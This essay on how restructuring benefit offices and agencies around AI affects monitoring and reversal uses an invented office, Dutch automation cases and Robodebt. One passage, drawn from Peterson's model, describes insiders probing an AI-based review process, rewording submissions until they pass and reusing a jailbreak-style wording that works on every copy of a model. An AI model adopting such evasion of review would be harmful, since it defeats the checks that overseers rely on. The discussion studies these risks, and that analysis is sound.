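# How restructuring institutions around AI affects monitoring and reversal

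## What it means to restructure an institution around AI

Restructuring an institution around artificial intelligence (AI) means changing its job roles, procedures, records and staffing so that its work depends on an AI system. Insurers, hospitals, banks and public agencies process large numbers of cases, and AI systems can now do many of the steps that people once did. *Redesign around AI* means rebuilding the work on the assumption that the AI system will remain available, rather than handing over a step and leaving everything around it unchanged.

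Redesigning an institution around AI raises the practical questions of whether it can still find out what its processes are doing and whether it can return to its earlier arrangement. Some writers expect redesign to remove checks that people perform even though no procedure requires them, and to end in lock-in, where undoing an arrangement is so difficult or expensive that an institution keeps it even though it would not choose it again. Others think formalised work is easier to inspect, or that institutions adapt well enough. They disagree partly because they use "monitoring" and "reversal" to mean different things.

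### Adding AI to the work, and rebuilding the work

*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI use into three stages, which can overlap within one organisation. Software development is among the first fields to show signs of all three. Under *augmentation*, a developer who gets stuck asks AI for a snippet of code and keeps writing the program. Under *automation*, the developer delegates whole chores, such as testing or documentation, but can still inspect any part of the workflow. Under *reconstruction*, AI agents plan, write and revise the code, while people define the problem beforehand and edit afterwards.

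The sequence of work changes only at the last stage, when designers reconstruct the workflow. They reorder the steps, drop some of them, and turn others into constraints that software applies and an auditor can inspect. By contrast, an office that uses AI to draft letters faster still sends each letter to the same desk for approval. Rothschild and colleagues compare this with the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and productivity surged only after they rearranged the factory floor. The paper does not apply the comparison to reversal, but switching back to a steam engine would also have been much easier than restoring the old floor.

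All eight authors work at Microsoft Research, and they want institutions to reach the third stage. They worry that firms will lock themselves into the forms, queues and approvals of the pre-AI era by automating them.

A firm can have an economic reason to take people out of the middle of a process, and not just off the tasks that machines do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps in one run, which the paper calls an AI chain, the data scientist checks only the finished report. That check takes the same effort whether AI did one step or three, so the only drawback of a longer chain is lower reliability. If three steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, all three succeed about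 86% of the time. Giving a middle step back to a person breaks the chain and adds a checkpoint, which requires more labour. A firm that minimises costs may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better in isolation.

The patterns they found in existing AI use are early evidence consistent with this mechanism, but they don't prove it. AI-executed steps came one after another far more often than chance would produce, and a given kind of step was more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI also did the neighbouring steps. In the model's short run, the firm fits AI into existing jobs at existing wages, which is close to adding AI. In the long run, the firm redraws the jobs, which is close to redesign.

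Institutions need not move through these stages in a straight line. Shirangi and Pittinsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design*, propose that organisations begin with routine tasks, then centralise decisions around AI, and then either stay centralised or use AI to return decisions to local staff. They expect some organisations to alternate between centralised and local decision-making. Their framework is theoretical and offers propositions for others to test, but it is a reason not to assume that every institution reaches "reconstruction" or stays there.

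Headcounts and usage logs are poor guides to which course an institution has taken. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead recording what AI agents may recommend, decide or execute, where people review the work, where they may *override* the system (depart from what it recommends), and what happens to unfamiliar cases and failures. Official figures from Singapore, cited in the paper, show why headcount misleads, since firms reported redesigning roles (18.9%) three times as often as cutting staff (6.2%).

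### An invented benefits office

To help keep the quantities distinct, the example below uses a made-up office that decides claims for a public benefit. Its figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

| | Before redesign | After redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received a year | 120,000 (10,000 a month) | 120,000 (10,000 a month) |
| Claims AI decides | 0 | 108,000 |
| Claims caseworkers decide | 120,000 | 12,000, all hard |
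| Caseworkers | 60 | 12 |
| Claims per caseworker a year | 2,000 | 1,000 |

After the redesign, AI decides nine claims in ten and no caseworker opens them. If the office had only added AI, it might have given each of the 60 caseworkers a tool that summarises the file, and a caseworker would still open and decide every claim.

In a real case of similar proportions, the Swedish city of Trelleborg automated decisions on social benefits and reduced its caseworkers from 11 to 3, according to the Eticas Foundation. The technology was older and simpler than current AI. AlgorithmWatch describes it as robotic process automation, which here means software that processes benefit applications by following fixed rules.

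### Tacit knowledge and unwritten checks

Suppose that, before the redesign, a clerk in the invented office opens a claim in which every box is complete and every document agrees. The clerk notices that the claimant, who has reported uneven earnings for years, has now reported the same round sum three months in a row. The clerk phones and learns that a relative filled in the form and guessed. This is an *unwritten check* (or tacit human checkpoint), a point where a person notices, questions or stops something although no procedure tells them to. After the redesign, a clerk can make that call only if the claim is among the 12,000 hard ones, and a form with every box complete may well look easy.

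Some of what the clerk used is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people use but cannot fully write down. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose often-quoted summary in *The Tacit Dimension* (reissued in 2009) is that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with skills such as cycling. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. They attend to the ride as a whole and rely on the many small muscular acts that make it up; if they turned their full attention to those acts, their riding would break down. Polanyi found the same structure in recognition. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but has to learn at the bedside, under a teacher, what the disease looks like in a patient. British police at the time helped witnesses build a likeness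 from a file of 550 facial characteristics, but the result was still only one clue among others.

The definition says "fully" because part of a skill can be written down. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the acts in a skill and that this helps in training, but the learner must still find the knack of combining them. Similarly, a procedure manual for the benefits office could list signs that catch some odd forms, but staff would learn to spot the rest by handling claims. Wu and colleagues observe that the high-volume, checkable tasks easiest to delegate to AI are also the ones on which junior workers develop this kind of judgement.

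Some unwritten knowledge, however, could be written down. Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *We Would Never Write That Down*, studied caseworkers in a Danish job centre, who must place each unemployed person in one of two legal categories, roughly "ready to work" and "ready for activation measures". Among themselves, the caseworkers divided the second group into "light" and "heavy" cases, depending on whether a job seemed realistic. They could have recorded these labels but chose not to on moral grounds, because the labels were provisional judgements of a person's character and did not belong in a permanent file. A team redesigning such an office could ask for every informal criterion and still not get them, and better interviewing might not help.

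Other informal work is missing from job descriptions but appears in other records. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) used computational text analysis on caseworkers' notes and found patterns of work that neither official job descriptions nor an earlier, extensive ethnography at the same agency had identified. For instance, the job descriptions mentioned paperwork for court, while the notes showed caseworkers going to court with parents to help them through the proceedings. Accompanying parents is more a form of help than a check, but a redesign based on job descriptions could miss such work.

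Organisational research treats this gap between rule and practice as normal. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, writes that everyday practice only partly follows management's rules and rests more on conventions that groups develop over time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the gap in delegation, where a group never fully specifies the goals it gives its members, who fill in the rest from context, common sense and norms. The paper adds that AI systems often lack this background, but its source for that claim is a 2015 article, which is too old to establish what current systems can do.

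Some human checks are written down. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients from income data, the government dropped an established practice in which compliance officers contacted recipients, examined the file and used legal powers to seek information from employers. The royal commission's account, reposted by Self-Employed Australia, lists this among the main departures from earlier practice. Officials could have seen that check in any description of the old process, unlike an unwritten check such as a clerk's phone call.

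### What people mean by reversal

The smallest kind of reversal is *undoing one decision*. The benefits office refuses a claim, a caseworker overturns the refusal, and the office pays the arrears. Even this depends on arrangements made beforehand. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies the actions of AI agents by what someone could restore or compensate for afterwards. In its examples, people may remember a public message after its author deletes it, and restoring a saved copy of a file can wipe out a colleague's later work.

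*Supplier replacement* means exchanging one AI system for another without changing the redesigned work. It may free the office from a bad contract or a faulty model, but afterward the office still has 12 caseworkers and AI decides 108,000 claims.

*Return to human work* means having people again do the work the AI system was doing. The office would have to find people to decide those 108,000 claims, procedures they can follow, and records they can read. Its reversal cost is everything it must spend or suffer to make this change.

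An institution can have one of these abilities without the others, and much of the writing on "reversible" AI concerns only the first. Wu and colleagues, for example, advise organisations to assign agents work in which actions are reversible and errors remain open to inspection. The benefits office could follow that advice fully, with every AI decision open to correction on appeal, and still have nobody left who could take the work back. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) comes closer to the larger kinds of reversal with the term "retained option value", which means the practical scope for changing course after an institution has committed resources. An office that can change suppliers has kept some of that scope, but it may still be unable to manage without a supplier.

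### Monitoring a decision and monitoring a process

*Monitoring* means being able to find out what an institution's processes are doing and whether they are going wrong. A caseworker who reviews one file can find out whether that decision followed the rules and fitted the facts, but even many such reviews may not show whether the office as a whole is drifting.

According to the Eticas Foundation, the municipality of Trelleborg reported that the number of people on benefits fell substantially after automation. That could mean that more people found work, that the system caught ineligible claims, or that it turned away people who qualified. A reviewer looking at a single refusal cannot tell which. Finding out requires comparing many cases over time, and ideally comparing them with people who never applied.

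Public administrators knew this long before AI. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Its recommendation *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) urged benefit programmes to build statistical systems for measuring accuracy, timeliness and fairness. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), a later recommendation, distinguishes such systems from appeals, which mainly correct individual cases. ACUS also warns agencies against judging quality by appeals alone, since appealed cases may not be representative. For example, a claimant whom an office overpays by mistake has little reason to appeal.

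Random sampling can also miss rare errors. Suppose the AI system in the invented office mishandles one claim in 200, always for the same unusual kind of household. It would make 540 wrong decisions a year among the 108,000. A random sample of 400 files would contain two of them on average, and about one such sample in seven would contain none. Reviewers could pick more files from households of that kind, but only if they already suspected a problem there. ACUS likewise says that targeted selection helps agencies study known problems but can miss others.

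The distinction also applies to human oversight of AI. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) contrast definitions that limit oversight to a person accepting or changing what the system proposes in a single decision with definitions that cover the system's whole life, including the choice whether to use it at all. The two authors favour the broader kind for public benefits, but also want people involved in individual decisions. Either kind of oversight achieves little unless its findings reach someone with the power to act. *Who Can Change Course?* gives the example of an advisory panel that improves awareness but whose findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment.

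### Two older cases of standardised work

Few institutions have been organised around current AI for long enough to show the long-term effects on monitoring or reversal. Two earlier technologies have a longer record. One is *enterprise resource planning* (ERP), integrated software that runs finance, purchasing, personnel and other functions on one set of standard processes. Organisations that installed ERP often changed their procedures to suit the software, so they faced a similar choice between adding a tool and reorganising their work around it.

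*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, direct, evaluate or discipline workers, as ride-hailing platforms do with drivers. Shirangi and Pittinsky note that it resembles Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" of the early twentieth century, which simplified tasks and moved decisions away from the people who performed them.

Both technologies standardised work before the current generation of AI, so researchers have had longer to study the consequences, including what staff did once the new system was in place. ERP software differs from modern AI because it applies written rules that people can look up, while nobody wrote out in advance how an AI system will treat each claim. Evidence from ERP should therefore be more useful for questions about staff, records and contracts than for questions about how the software fails.

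## The view that redesign removes checks and raises the cost of turning back

When the invented benefits office lets 48 caseworkers go, it loses most of the people who made unwritten checks and most of those who could decide claims without AI. The pessimistic view of redesign is that the same loss of staff makes an institution both less likely to notice a problem and less able to go back if it does. Its supporters, who come from public administration, political science and AI safety, have case studies for some steps of the argument but only reasoning for others.

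### From street-level to system-level bureaucracy

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about *street-level bureaucrats*, public employees who deal with citizens in person and have wide discretion over what those citizens receive. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces in three stages how such officials largely disappeared from two areas of Dutch government, student grants and traffic fines.

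| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What computers do | Store data | Assess cases from data that staff enter | Run the whole process |
| Human part in a single case | Full | Partial | None, unless the citizen objects |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |

Officials in the student grants department originally knew most of the students whose applications they decided. They sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing, or asked a dean about their progress. In the mid-1960s the department began using computers to store information and print decisions. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected. About ten years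 later, students were starting to enter the data themselves.

The phone calls ended without anyone having to decide to abolish them. Bovens and Zouridis explain that automating one step of a process forces an organisation to standardise the steps before it. To print standard decision letters, the department needed standard categories of decision. With those categories, it could assess more cases by a standard method, so it knew exactly which facts an assessment required. It could then standardise the form that collected those facts, which left no place for whatever an official might have learned by phone. Rising numbers of applicants also pushed the department to standardise, so computers were not the only cause.

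Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could settle for a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Under the new system, cameras recorded most speeding offences and a central agency's computers sent fixed fines. Prosecutors had sometimes reduced a fine when a driver proved that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not let them. At first, the agency did not print its telephone number on the penalty notice because it did not want drivers to contact it.

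The old system had serious faults. The head of the grants department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Officials gave women smaller grants than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis thought software had nearly eliminated this kind of arbitrariness, but they worried about rigidity and about the discretion that had moved to system designers. For instance, the designers of the student finance software built in a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court did not accept. A misreading in software affects everyone the rule covers, not just one caseworker's files. As a remedy, they proposed hardship clauses and a guarantee that a staff member would look at a citizen's situation on request, rather than a return to the old offices.

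The Dutch cases are good evidence that redesign removed particular checks, but nobody counted how many mistakes the phone calls had prevented. The cases also come from what Bovens and Zouridis call "decision-making factories", which apply if-then rules to thousands of similar files. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

Automation in the Netherlands later went much further. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77% of child benefit decisions in 2014 and came to decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. It also describes research that complicates the three-stage story. Inspectors whose work had gone digital still found ways to protect their discretion. In 2007 Jorna and Wagenaar found that frontline staff in two Dutch cases kept some freedom of judgement, but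 it had become hidden. Reports and management information systems had replaced the staff's personal contact with lawyers, policymakers and managers. Staff in such an office still provide unwritten checks, but their managers may no longer hear about the problems they find.

### Institutions that need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a much broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which covers economies, cultures and states as well as single institutions. They assume that large social systems serve human preferences fairly well now, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems depend on their labour and thinking. If AI replaces that labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI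 may pursue those rewards more effectively. Failures in one system can also spread to others, as when firms turn wealth into political influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that enough of these failures together could leave people unable to affect what happens to them.

For the benefits office, the most important part of this argument is the influence caseworkers have because the ministry needs them. Suppose the ministry wants the office to refuse many more claims on thin grounds. Before the redesign, it needs 60 caseworkers to carry out the policy. They can ask for written instructions, work slowly, complain to their union or resign, and the ministry has to take notice because claims will pile up. After the redesign, it needs 12 caseworkers, who never see most of the claims. The clerk's phone call in the earlier example protected one claimant from a mistake on a form, but the caseworkers'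 ability to obstruct a policy protects claimants in general, even if they never spot an individual error.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect institutions to invest less in human skills as they need them less, which would make people even less useful and increase reliance on AI further. They support their case by argument alone, without measuring how responsive institutions were before and after they automated. The argument also has a gap when applied to public services, because needing caseworkers gives influence to caseworkers, whose interests and prejudices may differ from those of claimants. In the Dutch case, for example, women received smaller grants.

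*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Robodebt. The scheme treated its debts as correct and left welfare recipients to prove otherwise, which insulated the cabinet from the policy's effects on people. According to the paper, a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints long before a royal commission stepped in. This is plausible because the staff who answer complaints in a manual office are often the same staff who issue debts, so complaints about a bad policy slow the issuing of new debts. Software can go on issuing debts however many complaints are waiting. But no manual scheme of the same size and design exists for comparison, and manual offices have also carried out harsh policies for years.

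### Staff who can refuse or report

Refusal matters most where an institution can use force. Governments rely on police forces, intelligence services and armies to stay in power. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways this reliance keeps a government tied to its population: the security services can refuse orders, individually or as whole organisations, and they can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do. A state that automated surveillance and fighting would depend less on their consent.

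A similar check exists in ordinary administration. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) imagines an executive who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to follow the law. In a traditional agency, the executive has to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively and write consistent justifications. Some may refuse, and others may leak the plan. If the agency has rebuilt its reviews around a language model, the executive's staff can process cases in bulk, generate plausible justifications and revise each submission until it passes.

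With fewer caseworkers, an unlawful instruction is less likely to be reported. Suppose each caseworker at the benefits office who has to apply such an instruction has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 95% with 60 caseworkers and about 46% with 12. If the instruction affects only claims that AI decides, the 12 caseworkers may never find out about it.

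Real colleagues share managers and a fear of dismissal, so they are not independent in this way. A large staff can stay silent together, and a report achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. Peterson also calls human discretion "double-edged", because a leader may find officials who are pliable or compromised. Developers can also train AI systems to refuse improper requests. However, someone who finds a wording that gets past one copy of a model can use it on every copy, while someone who persuades one official must still persuade the next. Peterson cites research in which attacks on one AI system sometimes worked on systems from other developers. This supports the claim about software, but Peterson has no count of how often officials have stopped an abuse by refusing.

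### Compliance routines that outlast the pressure behind them

Peterson's main concern is the review procedure that an agency builds to make its use of AI lawful and defensible. A language model's output may be uncertain, but the agency has to act on each case, so it adds thresholds, exception rules, standard reasons and records that turn the output into "pass" or "flag". Peterson calls the resulting boundary the *alignment surface*. The term refers to what gets through administrative review, not to whether an AI system shares human values.

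Large-scale use makes this boundary more rigid. If a share *x* of all cases goes through the AI process, and staff must review a share *q* of those by hand, then *x* times *q* cannot exceed the share that staff have time to review. The benefits office has enough staff to review 12,000 of its 120,000 claims, so if every claim goes through the AI process, the process can refer at most 10% to a caseworker. To stay within that limit, the office has to treat fewer claims as uncertain and apply standard treatment to the rest.

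Standard treatment makes open violations easier to detect. It also lets insiders learn what passes. A later government with bad intentions can submit an action, see whether the process flags it, change the wording or the order of steps, and try again. Peterson's formula for the chance that such a government succeeds in weakening democratic constraints while following procedure is

p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η*xs*)).

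Here *x* is the scale of AI use, *s* is the degree of standardisation, μ₀ is the vulnerability without either, and η measures how much vulnerability the two add in combination. Better safeguards lower μ₀ and η. With invented values of 0.05 for μ₀ and 0.5 for η, an agency with *x* and *s* both at 0.3 faces a risk of about 9%. If both rise to 0.9, the risk is about 37%. Because the formula multiplies scale by standardisation, increasing both raises the risk more than increasing either alone.

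Early standardisation may still reduce total risk because it exposes blatant abuse. Later rounds expose less and less that is new but keep making the boundary easier to learn, so beyond some point more standardisation can increase the risk. Peterson distinguishes records that help overseers from reusable approval criteria that help insiders. Reforms often combine the two, but in the model the records reduce risk and the criteria increase it.

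Automated routines can outlast the reason for creating them. For example, a budget crisis pushes a government to automate quickly. After the crisis ends, the next democratic government wants to keep the audit records and usually cannot rebuild the administration from scratch, so it repairs the riskiest parts. It stops when the next repair would cost more than it seems to be worth, which may leave the risk unacceptably high. The agency ends up with an arrangement that a government starting afresh in normal times would not have chosen.

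This result comes from a model, and part of the persistence follows from Peterson's assumption that the scale of the installed system stays fixed during repairs. A government that could easily shrink the system would not have the same problem. Researchers could check the model's prediction that, after a crisis, agencies with large installed systems undo only part of what they added.

### Path dependence

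*Path dependence* is a process in which early choices make later alternatives steadily less attractive or available. The economist W. Brian Arthur's 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* gives a standard model of it. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call *increasing returns*.

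Suppose an adopter who prefers B values it at 10 points more than A, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to its value. While the two technologies have similar numbers of users, people choose the one they prefer. Once A leads by more than 10 users, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. A run of early adopters who prefer A can create this lead, so the winner may be the technology that would have served people worse in the long run. Without these increasing returns, each technology would keep about half the market.

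Arthur's model fits the choice between AI suppliers better than the choice between AI and human work. In the model, a technology that people stop choosing stays as good as it was. But when an office stops using people to decide claims, its ability to do so without AI can decline, because staff leave and forget. If that happens, the pull towards lock-in is stronger than in Arthur's model, because human work gets worse as the AI improves with use.

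Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch applied the idea to organisations in 2009, in *Organizational Path Dependence*. They describe three phases:

1. **Preformation.** The organisation has a wide choice, though its history already influences it. Some decision or event then sets off a self-reinforcing process, often without anyone recognising its importance.
2. **Formation.** One pattern of action becomes dominant and the range of options narrows. People get better at what they practise, they save effort by following the same rules as others, new activities fit the existing ones, and everyone expects the pattern to continue. Leaving is still possible.
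3. **Lock-in.** The organisation can no longer easily leave the pattern, even if a better one exists. It may still vary the details.

In the benefits office, a trial of AI on one type of claim would be part of preformation. The decision to let 48 caseworkers go could be the event that starts the process. During formation, the remaining staff would become skilled at supervising the system, and other agencies would begin to rely on its output. The office would reach lock-in when it wanted to return to human work but could not afford to.

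A case can fit the three phases of path dependence without being evidence of it. An office may keep a system for ten years simply because it works well, and critics argue that researchers often mistake ordinary satisfaction for lock-in. At the Dutch student grants agency, students were complaining in large numbers by the mid-1990s, employees disliked their conveyor-belt jobs, and managers accepted that the agency had lost sight of its "customers". The agency responded by redesigning its computer systems and automating further, with help desk staff to answer questions. Path dependence could explain this response, but a sensible manager would also have chosen it if better software was the cheapest solution.

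Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, apply increasing returns to AI. In their model, an organisation sends tasks to whichever person or system offers the most value, which depends partly on quality relative to cost and partly on how well the surrounding work fits that person or system. Using a system more improves the fit, so it attracts still more tasks. They conclude that tasks will concentrate in the person or system with the highest lasting value. They have no data, and their conclusion holds only if better fit adds enough value. If it adds only a little, tasks can settle into a stable division between people and machines.

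### What accumulates after a redesign

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that once AI replaces human expertise, lost capability and sunk costs limit a government's ability to take its tasks back, a problem they call *dependency*. Their survey experiment in the United Kingdom gave people descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control, and those that stressed risks such as dependency sharply lowered both. The experiment measured how people react to the idea of dependency, not how hard it would be for a government to turn back.

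Money that an office has already spent on AI is a sunk cost. It is gone whether or not the office keeps the system, so it is no reason to keep it, although managers may treat it as one. The obstacles that matter are the further costs the office would face if it turned back.

Staff are the most obvious of these. Some former caseworkers find other jobs, move away or retire, and those who could return may have lost speed or missed changes in the law. People don't necessarily lose skill at the same rate as they leave, and how fast they lose it probably varies with the task. Even the 12 who stayed in the benefits office have seen only hard claims since the redesign. Experienced staff must also train the new ones. If the office returns to human work in year 1 with 36 former staff and 12 new ones, 48 experienced caseworkers must train 12 beginners. If it waits until year 5 and only 6 former staff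 come back, 18 experienced caseworkers must train 42 beginners.

Returning staff would also need to know the rules. Zouridis and colleagues describe the content of the decision rules as "virtually untraceable" in the two Dutch agencies, for child benefit and income tax, that van Eck studied in 2015 and 2016. Programmers had extended and patched the software for so many years that even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process. An office that uses a modern AI model may instead have no complete set of rules to extract. Its caseworkers would need an old manual, updated for every later change in the law, or a new one.

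Data formats can also make decisions harder to reverse. Officials correcting a mistake often need to change a decision retroactively, and the Dutch systems handled this badly. Once a decision was stored as a standard code in the database, staff who retracted it could not delete the code, only add a note that it was wrong. An office that wanted to reopen several years of AI decisions could face that problem thousands of times. A file that holds only the fields the software needed may also lack the letters and notes that a person would want to read.

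Other systems then come to depend on the first. When the Dutch child benefit agency decided a claim, it passed the result to another agency, whose computers began preparing an application for an income-related supplement. The tax authority's decisions went into a national income database that many other schemes used. A stoppage in one organisation could temporarily halt work in the next. If the benefits office had connections like these, some of the burden of reversing the redesign would fall on agencies that had no say in it.

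Legislators may have adapted too. The Dutch parliament passed a detailed student finance law that suited automated assessment, and traffic offences moved from criminal to administrative law in the same year that the new computer system was introduced. Restoring the old discretion in either area would have required new legislation, not just switching off the computers.

The effect of contracts is harder to judge from this evidence. Wuttke and colleagues reason that outside suppliers and standard tools weaken a government's bargaining power, but they do not examine particular contracts. A long minimum term makes it harder for a government to leave, while requiring the supplier to keep the service running during a handover and to return usable records makes it easier.

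The evidence on code, data and connected systems comes from real agencies, while the claims about contracts and lost expertise rest mostly on argument. Neither Dutch agency was trying to return to human work, so the case studies identify obstacles but don't estimate what it would take to overcome them.

### What turning back would cost the benefits office

To return to human work, the benefits office needs 48 more caseworkers. Suppose that recalling a former caseworker costs €5,000 in recruitment and retraining, and hiring and training a new one costs €30,000. In year 1 after the redesign, 36 former staff are willing to return, so the office pays €180,000 for them and €360,000 for 12 new people, a total of €540,000. If it waits until year 5, only 6 will return, so it pays €30,000 for them and €1.26 million for 42 new people, a total of €1.29 million.

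The hiring bill more than doubles, but the backlog of undecided claims may be a bigger problem. Suppose the office has to switch the AI system off before any new staff are ready. The 12 remaining caseworkers go back to the ordinary mix of claims and each decide 2,000 a year, as caseworkers did before the redesign. Together they decide 2,000 a month. The office receives 10,000 a month, so the backlog grows by 8,000 a month. It reaches 24,000 claims if restaffing takes 3 months and 96,000 if it takes 12.

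The backlog remains after the staff arrive. Sixty caseworkers can decide 10,000 claims a month, which is the number that come in, so the queue stays the same length without overtime or temporary staff. With 96,000 claims waiting, someone who applies on the day the office is back to full strength will wait nearly ten months for a decision. Clearing that queue would take 48 extra caseworkers a year.

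Waiting from year 1 to year 5 adds €750,000 to the hiring bill. Taking 12 months to restaff instead of 3 leaves another 72,000 claims undecided. The slower restaffing therefore costs more than the added hiring if each undecided claim costs the office and the claimant together more than about €10. For people who live on the benefit, the cost is likely to be much higher. The totals below use a deliberately low €20 per undecided claim.

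| | Restaffing takes 3 months | Restaffing takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Claims undecided | 24,000 | 96,000 |
| Hiring and delay, year 1 | €1.02 million | €2.46 million |
| Hiring and delay, year 5 | €1.77 million | €3.21 million |

Whether reversal is worth these sums depends on what the office gains afterwards. Let *H* be the yearly value of leaving the AI system, including the harm avoided and the supplier's fees saved, after subtracting the harm from mistakes that caseworkers would make instead. Let *W* be the yearly cost of employing the 48 additional caseworkers, *T* the number of years the office expects to benefit, *R* the hiring and training bill, and *D* the cost of delay. Reversal is worth it when

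(*H* − *W*) × *T* > *R* + *D*.

If the salaries cost more each year than the office gains from human work, returning to it always loses money, however quick and cheap the switch is. But if the office would be better off by €400,000 a year with human work and looks five years ahead, the gain is €2 million. That is enough to justify returning in year 1 if restaffing takes 3 months. If restaffing takes 12 months in year 5, the gain is no longer enough, and the office is locked in.

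If the office plans its return, it can avoid the backlog by keeping the AI system running until the new caseworkers are ready. The longer this takes, the longer the system's faults continue. With the fault imagined earlier, which affects one AI decision in 200, the office would make 135 more wrong decisions over 3 months or 540 over 12. Each could be serious for the household concerned, but far fewer people would be affected than the 96,000 left without any decision. The worst case is when the office has to stop using the system at once, because a court orders it to or its supplier fails, and nobody is ready to take over.

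## The view that formalised work is easier to inspect and correct

Some legal scholars, behavioural scientists and software researchers expect monitoring to improve when work follows written rules and leaves records, because unwritten checks are hard to inspect. The clerk's phone call about the round sums helped one claimant, but the benefits office kept no record of it. Nobody can check how many equally odd forms went through without a call, or whether the clerk phones claimants with familiar surnames and refuses the others. The head of the Dutch student grants department was also making an unwritten check when turning against a student for arriving by car.

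### Differences between people that nobody sees

People who decide similar cases often reach very different results, and their managers rarely find out. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, define noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical". Their essay *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise’* (Kahneman and colleagues, 2021) uses a bathroom scale to distinguish noise from bias. A scale that always reads too heavy is biased, while one that gives the same person a different reading each time is noisy.

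An office that decides each case once cannot measure its own noise, because it never learns how a second caseworker would have decided the same case. Researchers can measure noise by giving many people the same case. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges considered 16 hypothetical cases. They all agreed on prison in only three, according to a University of Chicago podcast with Sunstein. In one case the average term was 8.5 years and the longest was life.

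Judges who read short descriptions with nothing at stake may answer carelessly. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (2026) avoids this problem by using a Polish exam for early-career judges, whose careers depended partly on the result. All 232 candidates had six and a half hours to study the same court file of over 100 pages, choose a sentence and justify it. Some gave the defendant a small fine and others a long prison term. Carelessness is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, although experienced judges might differ less.

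Written rules can narrow the gaps between judges' sentences. A 1984 law led to mandatory sentencing guidelines for US federal judges, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory. The podcast cites research which found that under the mandatory guidelines, harsh judges gave sentences almost three months longer than their colleagues did, and that this difference about doubled once the guidelines became advisory. The sentencing gap between Black and white defendants convicted of the same crime also grew. Many judges had disliked the mandatory guidelines because the rules kept them from fitting the sentence to the offender. Less variation also does not prove that the sentences were right, since judges can apply a biased rule consistently.

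### Rerunning a decision with one fact changed

Sunstein also contributed to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), which argues that investigators can prove discrimination more easily when an algorithm makes the decision. Suppose a firm hires fewer women than men. The hiring manager may lie about the reason or not know it. If a lawyer asks whether a rejected woman would have been hired if she were a man, even a cooperative manager can only guess. Statistics may not reveal the reason either, for example if the firm has hired 10 people in five years and 20 qualifications could have mattered.

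Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do just by reading its code. But an investigator can run it repeatedly, change one fact about an applicant each time, and compare the results.

The argument concerns prediction systems, which involve two algorithms. The *screener* scores each applicant, and the *trainer* builds the screener from past cases. People choose the past cases, the outcome to predict and the facts the trainer may use. If a police force chooses arrests as the outcome, the screener will score applicants who are likely to make many arrests above those who are good at building trust in a neighbourhood. An investigator with the right records can find that choice and ask whether it was reasonable, whereas a human recruiter with the same preference might never state it.

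The benefits office could use this method to test whether a claimant's country of birth affects the AI system's decisions. It would take 10,000 old claims, change only the country of birth and run them again. Because a language model may give different answers to the same question, the office should also rerun the claims unchanged. If 100 decisions change in the unchanged set and 400 in the altered set, random variation probably doesn't explain the difference.

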